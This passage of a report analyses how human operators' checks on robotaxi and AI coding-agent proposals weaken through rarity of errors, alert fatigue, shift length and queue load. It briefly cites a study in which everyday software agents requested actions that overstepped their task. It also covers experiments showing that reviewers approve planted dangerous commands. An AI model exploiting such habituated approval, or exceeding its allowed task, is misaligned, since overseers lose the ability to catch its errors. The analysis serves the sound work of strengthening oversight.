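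Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare, so haste doesn't explain everything. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists. In the research behind that figure, radiologists missed about 12% of the cancers in a test set where half the cases were positive. Wolfe estimates in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite similar findings for airport security officers and drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. Of these tasks, driving is the closest to a remote operator's.

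The rarity of each kind of target also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of this gap may exist because players knew the rarest items less well. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more of whichever target type was rarer, even when the overall rate of targets stayed the same. An operator who rejects a blocked path every day could therefore still miss a once-a-year error about a school bus.

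Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Paying people more for finding rare targets helps, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity influenced people more than pay did when the two conflicted.

Becker and colleagues had more success with extra targets. In their experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with known answers, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the real Ts. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although an earlier version of this remedy by Wolfe's group had increased them. When students looked for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the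 extra displays. Seeded errors would therefore mostly help operators catch the kinds of error that the company seeds.

Judging a robot's plan is very different from finding a letter. An experiment that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993 is closer to the operator's task. People flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and a robot that is nearly always right has very constant reliability.

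### Dismissed warnings in hospitals and browsers

Hospitals have studied repeated requests for longer than robot companies have. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. Unlike with a robot's request, the human makes the proposal and the machine checks it. But overriding a warning resembles approving a robot's action, because both let something potentially dangerous go ahead.

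*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. When experts checked the patients' records, they judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. They agreed with at least 63% of the overridden allergy alerts, but in some studies with only 27% of the overridden alerts about patients' kidneys.

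An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the overrides were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug combinations in primary care. Doctors accepted 40% and overrode 60%, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. If that sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19 of every 100 warnings. If every accepted warning also deserved acceptance, they heeded about two-thirds of the warnings that mattered. The true share could be higher or lower, since the sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode most often, and some accepted warnings may have been needless.

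The harm from these overrides seems small but real. According to CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, an intensive care study found that about four in five overrides were appropriate, and that the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with an actual or potential drug injury. An earlier review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), identified seven such injuries.

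Doctors mostly override warnings that are needless, but seeing so many of them may also lead doctors to dismiss the useful ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Primary care clinicians were less likely to accept alerts the more they received, particularly when the alerts were repeats. But their response to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over time, and a heavier workload alone had no clear effect. This suggests that repeated alerts for the same patient reduce clinicians' responsiveness more than months of using the system do.

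Similar evidence comes from web browsers. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, and Firefox users clicked through 33%. These warnings are often false alarms caused by badly configured websites. For malware and phishing warnings, the rates in both browsers were between 7% and 23%. These differences show that users didn't ignore all warnings equally.

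People do habituate somewhat to repeated warnings. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings, and activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Activity dropped less when the warnings changed their appearance.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, often stop to ask permission. The developer then clicks to approve an action the agent has proposed, which is much closer to confirming a robot's action remotely than responding to a drug alert is.

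Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate can't establish that, because most commands are routine and deserve approval.

Anthropic's stronger evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

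With a catch rate of 13.6%, a 97% approval rate would be consistent with any share of dangerous commands from zero to 22%.

The drop from 17% to 5% is the most direct published measurement of how a run of harmless requests affects scrutiny. It can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of learning that danger is rare, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has experienced both. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command appeared.

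There are two other reasons to be cautious about the study. Anthropic ran it to justify replacing many human approvals with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. But the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so anyone who read them carefully could probably have seen the danger.

Other evidence comes from self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone did not seem to protect them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under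 time pressure.

Users who tire of the prompts can also turn them off. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. This shift from management by consent to management by exception isn't necessarily careless.

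Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while their approval of human-written code fell. They also wrote about 22% fewer comments per review by the end. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but acknowledge that the agents may have improved. The drop in comments fits either explanation, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Even the later approval rate is too low to suggest rubber-stamping.

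People may not notice their own lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the defect when a test visibly failed, but when nothing flagged it, they often missed it and remained confident. In earlier interviews, one person recalled checking the system's work at first, then deciding, "I can offload this." Another said that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". A remote operator whose wrong answer led to no crash or complaint would get no such warning.

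### How much applies to a stopped robot?

An operator has time to examine the scene when a robot has stopped and is waiting. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts older studies of sustained watching, in which signals appeared briefly and vanished, with medical screening, in which an image stays until the expert moves on. A request from a stopped car is more like screening, so the rarity results should apply to it better than findings about brief signals do. However, a cyclist in live video can still appear and vanish.

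Remote operators also have a different stake in the decision. A doctor who overrides a warning is defending an order they just wrote, and a developer who approves a command wants to get on with a project. Remote operators have neither motive, and answering requests is their job, so a request doesn't interrupt them. But Waymo's agents have no prior knowledge of each scene, while the doctor knows the patient and the developer knows the project.

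Variety in the questions could also slow habituation. A Waymo agent may deal with cones, a dirty seat and a dark traffic signal within a few minutes. But the questions probably still appear in the same window with the same buttons, and the browser research suggests that a familiar appearance is enough to reduce attention.

Scrutiny fell in tasks as different as reading X-rays and approving commands, so it is safer to infer that it also falls among robot operators than to infer by how much. The 5% from coding prompts and the override rates from hospitals should not be used as estimates for robot fleets.

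### Fewer errors, fewer catches

Improving a robot's plans may make the remaining errors harder to catch, because operators expect them less and the software has already removed the obvious ones.

When errors become rarer, operators may catch a smaller share of them but still let fewer through. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment, people missed about four times as large a share of targets when one image in 100 contained a target as when one in two did. But because targets were 50 times rarer, misses per 1,000 images fell from about 35 to 3.

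The same arithmetic works for a fleet. The table shows how many wrong proposals operators approve out of 100,000. The 60% catch rate is close to what people achieved in the 2026 study of everyday software agents, where seven of the 18 requests overstepped the task. The 14% rate is close to the result for Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command. The 90% rate is an assumption.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 14% | No checking |
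|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 400 | 860 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 86 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 |

As the earlier example showed, improving the robots from one wrong proposal in 100 to one in 1,000 brings no gain if operators go from catching 90% of errors to catching none. In both cases they approve 100 wrong proposals in every 100,000. If they still catch 14% after the improvement, they approve 86, so harm falls slightly. If the robots improve tenfold again, operators approve at most ten, even if they have stopped looking.

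The total number of missed errors falls as long as errors become rarer by a larger factor than the miss rate grows. The miss rate can't exceed 100%, so an operator who misses 10% of errors can become at most ten times worse. If the robots' error rate falls by more than a factor of ten, fewer errors get through even if the operator stops paying attention completely.

The reply is therefore correct about totals if the number of proposals stays the same, but not if the fleet grows as fast as the software improves. With ten times as many proposals, the 86 would become 860.

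A company that still relied on the 90% it had measured when errors were common would also overestimate its safety. After the first improvement, it would expect ten wrong approvals and get 86.

Better software may send people fewer requests, as Waymo's cars now do, without making errors rarer among the proposals they see. If the cars have stopped sending requests about easy scenes, the remaining requests could contain a larger share of errors than before. The rarity of errors would then be less of a problem, although each decision would be harder. Only the companies know whether errors have become rarer or more common among the proposals.

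### Hours on duty

Attention can also decline with time, whatever the error rate. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Many later studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, found a similar decline.

A Zoox tactician who monitors the fleet has a job like this. A Waymo agent who waits for requests doesn't have to watch for anything, since an alert signals each request. Fatigue from a long shift and habituation to similar questions are probably bigger concerns for that agent.

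Four of the seven companies that wrote to Markey disclosed their operators' hours.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and additional breaks of unstated length, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes, in the daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours in the seat, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
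| Waymo | Nine hours in the examples given, including 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Agents can log out whenever they are tired |

Research on industrial accidents gives some support for limits on working hours. In a 2003 review, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker estimated that the risk of an accident or injury was about 27% higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones, and about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. These figures are a reason to worry about Aurora's 12-hour night shifts, though factory injuries are only a weak proxy for wrong approvals. Interiano points out that Aurora's specialists have fatigue training and can report tiredness without being punished. They also work fewer days a week than most people.

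The same kind of research supports frequent breaks. In a factory study that Tucker, Folkard and Ian Macdonald published in 2003, injuries were about twice as likely in the last half hour before a break as in the first half hour after one. May Mobility's rule fits this pattern better than Tesla's two short breaks, though nobody appears to have published evidence for exactly 75 minutes. Mackworth's observers were already doing worse after 30 minutes, but their task was more monotonous than answering requests.

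Waymo's software hands an agent's work to others as soon as the agent logs out, so the agent can take a break without leaving a car waiting. But agents have to notice that they need a break, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants often felt confident while missing defects. One of their interviewees said that when busy, "I might not even realize" that checking had become mindless. Agents who know that Waymo also scores their handling time may be reluctant to step away.

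May Mobility relies less on self-assessment, since its managers watch for fatigue and can take an agent off duty. Tesla wrote that its software detects inattentiveness or distraction. Such software might detect closed eyes or a turned head, but would have more trouble detecting that an operator is looking at the screen and clicking without thinking.

All of these rules are based on hours or minutes, and the companies disclosed none based on the number of requests. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, which an operator with 200 requests in an eight-hour shift would reach after about two hours. On a quiet night that operator might get far fewer than 50, while a city-wide power failure could bring 50 nearly identical questions about dark traffic signals in a much shorter time. A break after a set number of similar requests, or a switch to a different type of request, would address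 habituation more directly than a time limit. A company could test this by giving operators the same recorded wrong proposals at the start of a shift, after a long run of similar requests, and just after a break.

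## What happens to the check as each operator serves more robots?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. By October the fleet had reached about 4,000, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Unless the company hires agents as fast as it adds cars, or the cars ask for help less often, cars will wait longer for an answer or agents will spend less time on each request.

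### What the ratio counts

Waymo's agents answer requests rather than watch cars, so an agent isn't following 43 video feeds. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose members also deal with collisions, police and towing. The 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, including those charging or being cleaned. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If they average 15 mph, which is a guess, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent.

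In its letter to Markey, Waymo treated its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential but gave its numbers of agents and cars. It has not published a newer count of agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ratio has changed since the fleet grew.

Other companies have published ratios that mean something different. In 2025 the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai told investors that one remote assistant could effectively monitor 20 vehicles, and that it was confident of reaching 30 by the end of the year. In its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the company reported a fleet of more than 1,400 vehicles and better "remote assistant efficiency", but it gave no ratio, and it is unclear whether it reached 30. If "monitor" means watching, Pony.ai's assistants have a harder job per car than Waymo's agents.

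Cruise came closest to revealing how busy its operators were. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that remote staff were assisting the cars 2% to 4% of the time on average. The company also told CNBC that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. These figures imply that assistants spent between 30% and 80% of their time handling requests. This share, called utilisation, affects the quality of the check more directly than the number of cars per assistant does.

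### A queue with illustrative numbers

Utilisation depends on the number of cars per operator, how often each car requests help, and how long each answer takes. The seven companies keep their request rates secret, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends two requests an hour, and an agent spends 20 seconds on each. Each hour's 6,000 requests take about 33 hours of work, which keeps 70 agents busy 48% of the time. If the fleet doubles and nothing else changes, they are busy 95% of the time. To get back to 48%, they would have to spend 10 seconds on each request.

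The table applies the same assumptions to the fleet sizes in the news. The goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 comes from *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The last column shows how infrequent the cars' requests would have to be for 70 agents to be busy at most 70% of the time, a limit from an experiment described below.

| Fleet | Cars per agent | Utilisation of 70 agents | Requests per car per hour that keep utilisation at 70% |
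|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (February 2026) | 43 | 48% | 2.9 |
| 4,000 (October 2026) | 57 | 63% | 2.2 |
| 6,000 (double February's fleet) | 86 | 95% | 1.5 |
| 8,000 (reported goal for the end of 2026) | 114 | 127% | 1.1 |
| 20,000 (reported plan for the end of 2027) | 286 | 317% | 0.4 |

A utilisation above 100% means requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, so the queue grows until cars stop sending requests or agents start rushing.

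Two requests per car per hour may be too many. Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips are about 2,400 an hour, so that rate implies two and a half requests per paid trip. With one request per trip, 70 agents would be busy only 19% of the time. An operator handling 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, the pace assumed earlier for the airport comparison, would be busy 14% of the time. The published ratio of 43 cars per agent is therefore consistent both with agents who are mostly waiting and with agents who are busy half the time.

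Waymo's cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, but those requests still add to the workload when an agent has already opened the video. This may also encourage agents to rush, since an agent who looks for long will often find that the car has moved on.

### Short waits can hide a lack of spare capacity

Telephone companies have used a formula for such queues since the early twentieth century. It assumes that calls arrive independently and at random, and that handling times vary widely around an average. In the example, it predicts that almost no request waits when the 70 agents are busy 48% of the time. When they are busy 95% of the time, about six in ten requests wait, but the average wait is only about 3.5 seconds because one of the agents finishes a request every third of a second.

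At 95% of capacity, the average wait alone would give a manager little reason to worry. But if requests rose by 10%, agents could not keep up, and the queue would grow by ten requests a minute for as long as the rise lasted.

Agents working at their normal pace would clear a sudden burst of 500 extra requests in about five minutes if they had been 48% busy, but would need about 50 minutes if they had been 95% busy.

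Bursts of requests happen because cars in the same city meet the same problem at the same time. In December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a backlog of confirmation requests delayed answers, which in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company didn't disclose how many crossings involved a request, how long cars waited or whether agents answered faster than usual.

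The last omission matters most for the check, because a rushed approval that happens to be right leaves no trace, whereas people can easily see and film stationary cars.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a term for the number of robots one person can handle at once, which is fan-out. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed estimating it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. Then

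fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

A car that asks for help twice an hour and needs 20 seconds each time can be left alone for about 1,780 seconds between requests. Its fan-out, the number of such cars one agent could in principle serve, is therefore 90. The agent could reach that limit only by working without a pause, and only if requests never overlapped. With 43 cars, the agent is working at 48% of that limit, the utilisation calculated above.

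Real limits are lower because robots have to wait for the operator. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, whose experiment with drone operators is discussed above, published a correction in 2008 that added the time vehicles lose while the operator is busy elsewhere, reorienting, or unaware that a vehicle needs help. In their drone simulation, these waits cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67%. Failure to notice was the largest cause, and alerting the operator to each request should prevent most of it. Waymo's agents would therefore probably lose less capacity than the drone operators did.

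Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep moving, but not whether the person's decisions are right. An operator who approves every request in two seconds has a fan-out of 900, ten times that of a colleague who studies the scene for 20 seconds. A company that tried to raise fan-out without also measuring its catch rate could do so by having operators approve requests without checking them.

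### Experiments with more vehicles and more prompts

In 2007 Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which one person redirected missiles in flight to new targets. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70% of the time, and suggested using that figure to plan staffing for other kinds of vehicle.

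In the illustrative queue, 70 agents reach the 70% threshold at a fleet of about 4,400 cars. That threshold is a sensible warning level but a weak guide to when rubber-stamping starts. The missiles in the study all belonged to one mission that the operator had to keep in mind, whereas Waymo's agents can forget each car after answering. The study also measured how well people retargeted missiles, not how often they caught wrong proposals. Catch rates might therefore start falling well before 70%, or stay steady beyond it.

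Cummings, Andrew Clare and Christin Hart studied something closer to approval in 2010. Their participants supervised a small group of unmanned vehicles of different types while software kept working out new schedules and prompted them to consider one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Frequent replanning raised workload and lowered the vehicles' overall performance. Participants who ignored the prompts and replanned on their own timetable had the worst results, because doing so added to their work and kept the vehicles from using their full capacity.

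This experiment shows that a machine can prompt operators too often, and that the harm goes beyond annoying them. It doesn't show that operators should agree more readily. People who cooperated with the software did well because its schedules were generally worth considering. If the researchers had planted harmful schedules, the same people might have done worst.

The most relevant experiment for driverless cars is in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), in which 23 people guided simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane road. One to four cars requested help at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. Over 12 rounds, each person handled 30 requests using three ways of specifying a car's path.

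Participants' workload ratings, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. They also left more requests unresolved, and stopped cars spent longer without attention. This happened with every method, but most sharply when people had to draw the path with the mouse.

The quality of the guidance fell too. One measure of how far cars strayed from the middle of a lane averages over the cars and corrects for how far they had travelled. It rose from 100 with one request to 117 with two and 134 with three, and was 125 with four. The total distance strayed was about four times as high with four requests as with one, but this overstates the decline. The total adds up all the cars on the screen, so it would have quadrupled even if each car had been guided equally well.

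Eye tracking showed that when several cars needed help, participants spent more than a quarter of their looking time on a side panel that displayed another vehicle. An operator deciding whether a crossing is clear would spend that time looking at a different street.

The participants were 24 on average and had never done this work. They also faced a fixed deadline, which gave them two minutes for one car but only 30 seconds per car for four. Trained operators who receive one request at a time should do better. The study included no deliberately wrong proposals, so it supports the claim that simultaneous requests degrade performance but doesn't show how much they would lower the share of errors operators catch.

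### What a shorter look costs

The signal detection model can fill some of this gap if we assume that each second of looking adds an independent piece of noisy evidence. The noise then averages out, so the operator's ability to tell wrong proposals from right ones, *d′*, grows with the square root of time. If 20 seconds gives a *d′* of 2, 10 seconds gives 1.41.

The table shows what an ideal operator would do if, as before, one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false rejection. The last column gives the loss that checking prevents per 1,000 proposals, measured in false rejections. Approving everything unseen would mean a loss of 100.

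| Time per proposal | *d′* | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Loss prevented per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.00 | 4% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 1.41 | 18% | 1.0% | 8 |
| 20 seconds | 2.00 | 44% | 1.6% | 28 |
| 30 seconds | 2.45 | 61% | 1.5% | 46 |
| 40 seconds | 2.83 | 73% | 1.3% | 60 |

Halving the review time from 20 to 10 seconds cuts the catch rate from 44% to 18%, even though the operator is no more careless. Less time gives the operator weaker evidence, and because errors are rare, fewer scenes look bad enough to a sensible operator to justify a refusal. If the fleet doubles and operators halve their review time to keep up, they approve nearly three times as many wrong proposals.

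The square root is a simplification that could overstate or understate the effect of a shorter look. A trained agent may see everything useful in a simple scene within a few seconds, so a shorter look would barely lower the catch rate. But agents also need time to work out where the car is and what it is proposing to do. If that takes six seconds, cutting the total from 20 seconds to 10 leaves four seconds for inspection instead of 14, and the catch rate in the model falls to 5%.

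Experts may miss much more when they work faster. In a small 2015 study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read some abdominal scans at their usual speed and others about twice as fast. They made a major miss in 10% of the scans at normal speed and in about 27% at the faster speed. Scans contain far more to search through than a view of a blocked lane, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be for remote operators.

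People also tend to speed up without being told to. In 2009, Diwas KC and Christian Terwiesch reported that hospital staff worked faster when the load rose, and that long periods of overwork were followed by more deaths among heart surgery patients. No company has published how its operators' review times change as the queue grows, although any company that logs its requests could calculate this.

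### When it is better to skip a request

When requests queue up, giving each one a little time can be the wrong policy, as Vaibhav Srivastava, Ruggero Carli, Cédric Langbort and Francesco Bullo showed in 2014. They modelled an operator whose chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve as they spend more time on a task. The first seconds help little, the next ones help a lot, and later ones add less and less. Tasks keep arriving while the operator works, and each waiting task adds a penalty. Under the best policy, the operator gives some tasks adequate time and may drop others without processing them.

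This is because time spent on the flat early part of the curve is nearly wasted. The last column of the table above has the same shape, with five seconds of checking preventing almost no loss and 20 seconds preventing a good deal.

Suppose agents have only enough time for an average of 10 seconds per proposal. The model then allows three ways to spend it.

| Use of the same total time | Overall catch rate | Loss prevented per 1,000 proposals |
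|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds on every proposal | 18% | 8 |
| 20 seconds on a random half, the rest approved unseen | 22% | 14 |
| 30 seconds on a random third, the rest approved unseen | 20% | 15 |

In this example, an operator does better by deliberately approving two-thirds of the proposals without checking them than by glancing at all of them. The operator catches a similar share of bad proposals either way, and much of the gain comes from rejecting fewer good ones after a hasty look.

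Choosing which proposals to examine brings a much larger benefit. If the software could pick a third of the requests that contained two-thirds of the errors, agents who spent 30 seconds on each of those would catch about 48% of all wrong proposals in the same total time. The software could do this without identifying which proposals are wrong, as long as it ranked a question about a school bus's lights above one about whether a seat is dirty.

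An operator can skip a request without approving it. A robot that gets no answer could stay where it is, take a slower route that needs no permission, or follow a cautious rule such as treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Which of these is acceptable depends on where the robot has stopped. Srivastava and colleagues' result is also mathematical and assumes that the operator's accuracy curve is known, but no fleet has published such a curve.

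Explicitly skipping a check has another advantage over rushing it, because the log would show that nobody examined the request. Managers could then use the number of unexamined requests to decide how many operators to hire.

### Pooling and certification

The queue model strongly supports sharing requests among all the agents. If each agent served a fixed group of 86 cars and was 95% busy, requests would wait about 400 seconds on average. If all 70 agents shared one pool of requests and were equally busy, the average wait would be 3.5 seconds. Waymo's common pool and Tesla's shared request queue both have this advantage. The drawback is that the agent knows nothing about the car before the request arrives.

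Waymo's certification rules split the pool of agents, and only the US-based Event Response Team handles the most complex emergencies. This should improve accuracy because agents practise particular tasks, and software can easily reject unsuitable agents. But dividing the 70 agents into seven groups of ten, each handling its own type of request, would raise the average wait at 95% utilisation from 3.5 to about 35 seconds.

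A burst of requests in a single category would strain a specialised group even more. During the San Francisco power failure, agents certified for dark traffic signals may have faced a long queue while those certified only for occupancy checks had little to do. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether this happened. Training most agents for the few request types that arrive in bursts would reduce the problem, but each agent would have more skills to maintain.

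### Priority

A simple queue serves the oldest request first, even when another robot needs help more. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied rules for assigning a few people to many robots that learn from the help they get. Their software repeatedly scores every robot and sends free operators to those with the highest scores. Each operator stays with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

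The proposed rule for allocating human help puts stuck robots first, then robots whose software is uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period it ignores the stuck robots, because the robots learn more when people spend that time on demonstrations. In simulations with 100 robots, the rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much task performance per unit of human effort as the other rules tested. People took over the controls in the benchmark's movement and manipulation tasks, so the results provide no evidence about approvals.

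*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) describes software that learns an operator's priorities from which of four robots they choose to control, then uses that pattern to choose among 12 robots for them. In a simulated navigation task, 12 people did significantly better when the software chose for them than when they chose on their own.

The method assumes that how badly one robot needs help doesn't depend on the others, but in city traffic it does. A commentary on the San Francisco power failure from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could require freeing certain cars before others, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The oldest request in the queue might come from a blocked car that cannot move whatever the agent answers.

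Priority rules also tend to merge the choice of which request an agent opens next with the choice of how long the agent looks at it. A fleet should keep these separate, basing the first on how serious a delay would be and the second on how serious a mistake would be. A car blocking a fire engine should go first. A car that is in nobody's way but proposes to pass a school bus can wait, and the agent should then take time over the answer. A single "urgent" flag for both choices will push operators to hurry some of the decisions that most need care.

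### Asking less often

After the San Francisco failure, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. It also began refining the confirmation rules it had set "out of an abundance of caution" in early deployment. These changes reduce the number of requests that arrive together, which is the most direct remedy for a burst.

The change also removes a human check, so its effect on safety depends on what that check was catching. If agents almost never said no at a dark signal, or said no at random, the confirmation did little but add delay. If they sometimes noticed a fast car on the cross street that the software had missed, the change removes a protection. Waymo published no figures that would distinguish these cases, though its logs should contain them. A company can't know which types of request it can safely stop sending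 to operators until it has measured what they catch on each type.

### Spare staff and a smaller active fleet

Spare capacity protects the check because an agent with no queue has no reason to rush. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it sets staffing by forecasting requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. It can also move work automatically between its four centres and call in additional agents. Such forecasts work well for a Friday evening but badly for a blackout, because there are few past blackouts to base them on.

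A company that hires enough agents to handle the largest burst of requests will leave them with little to do on most days. It pays more in wages, and agents who rarely get a request may lose focus or be slow to respond. To help them stay attentive, agents could work through the recorded wrong proposals described earlier when the queue is empty, and stop as soon as a real request arrives.

The alternative is to reduce demand on operators. Zoox monitors in real time how busy its tacticians are across its centres. According to its letter to Markey, it will cut the number of robotaxis available, bring in more tacticians or transfer sessions to another centre when needed. None of the other six letters describes limiting the fleet to match the staff.

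This is probably the strongest of the queue remedies that companies have disclosed, because it limits utilisation directly and doesn't require operators to do anything differently. In the illustrative model, a cap of 70% would let 70 agents support about 4,400 cars. However, Zoox didn't disclose what level triggers its cap or how often it has acted. A cap is also least attractive when it is most needed, since demand for rides and for help is likely to peak at the same time. It works slowly too, because cars already carrying passengers can't leave the road at once. When San Francisco officials asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service and had cars pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

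### Safe waiting as the default

If a robot can wait without harm, the queue puts no pressure on the operator. A parked delivery robot or a taxi at the kerb can usually wait for several minutes. In these cases management by consent works as intended, and a late answer only delays the robot.

The San Francisco cars waited by default, but in the wrong places. Waiting at a crossing is dangerous or disruptive to others, so a car that sends a question from there needs a quick answer. The operator would have time to check properly if the car sent the question from half a block away or after moving to the kerb. Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if no specialist answers, and Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with their agents.

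Engineers can protect the check by changing when and where a robot asks for confirmation, without changing the operator's screen. Drones can't wait as long for an answer, so their fleets need more spare operators per vehicle or fewer decisions that depend on a quick confirmation.

### Rating operators on speed

Waymo and Motional both measure their agents partly on speed, and Motional counts both the time to connect a request and the time to resolve it. Tesla's letter doesn't mention a time target for individuals, although its weekly audits cover unspecified "remote recovery metrics". None of the letters says that speed affects pay.

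Connection time mostly reflects how many people are on duty, so it is a good measure of management. Resolution time includes the inspection, so pressing individuals to shorten it could undo the check. In the model above, an agent who answers in 10 seconds looks twice as productive as one who takes 20 seconds, but catches less than half as many errors. When errors are rare, their correctness scores will barely differ.

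A company needs handling times to plan staffing. It can also use them to find very slow agents who may need training, and needlessly long answers that leave a car waiting in traffic, which is a hazard. None of this requires ranking agents by speed. A company could use team averages, and look at an individual's times only alongside that person's catch rate on recorded proposals. It could also set expected times by type of request, so that an agent who spends 30 seconds on a request involving a school bus isn't rated below one who spends the shift on occupancy checks.

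The company could use the same records to find how many robots an operator can serve before the check weakens. Each recorded wrong proposal has a time stamp, so the company can match it to how busy the queue was at that moment. If the catch rate falls once utilisation passes 60%, that is the fleet's own limit, and the company doesn't need to rely on one from a missile simulation. A company that plans to multiply its fleet by five would have good reason to run this test before adding the cars.

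## Which ways of presenting a proposal help operators catch errors?

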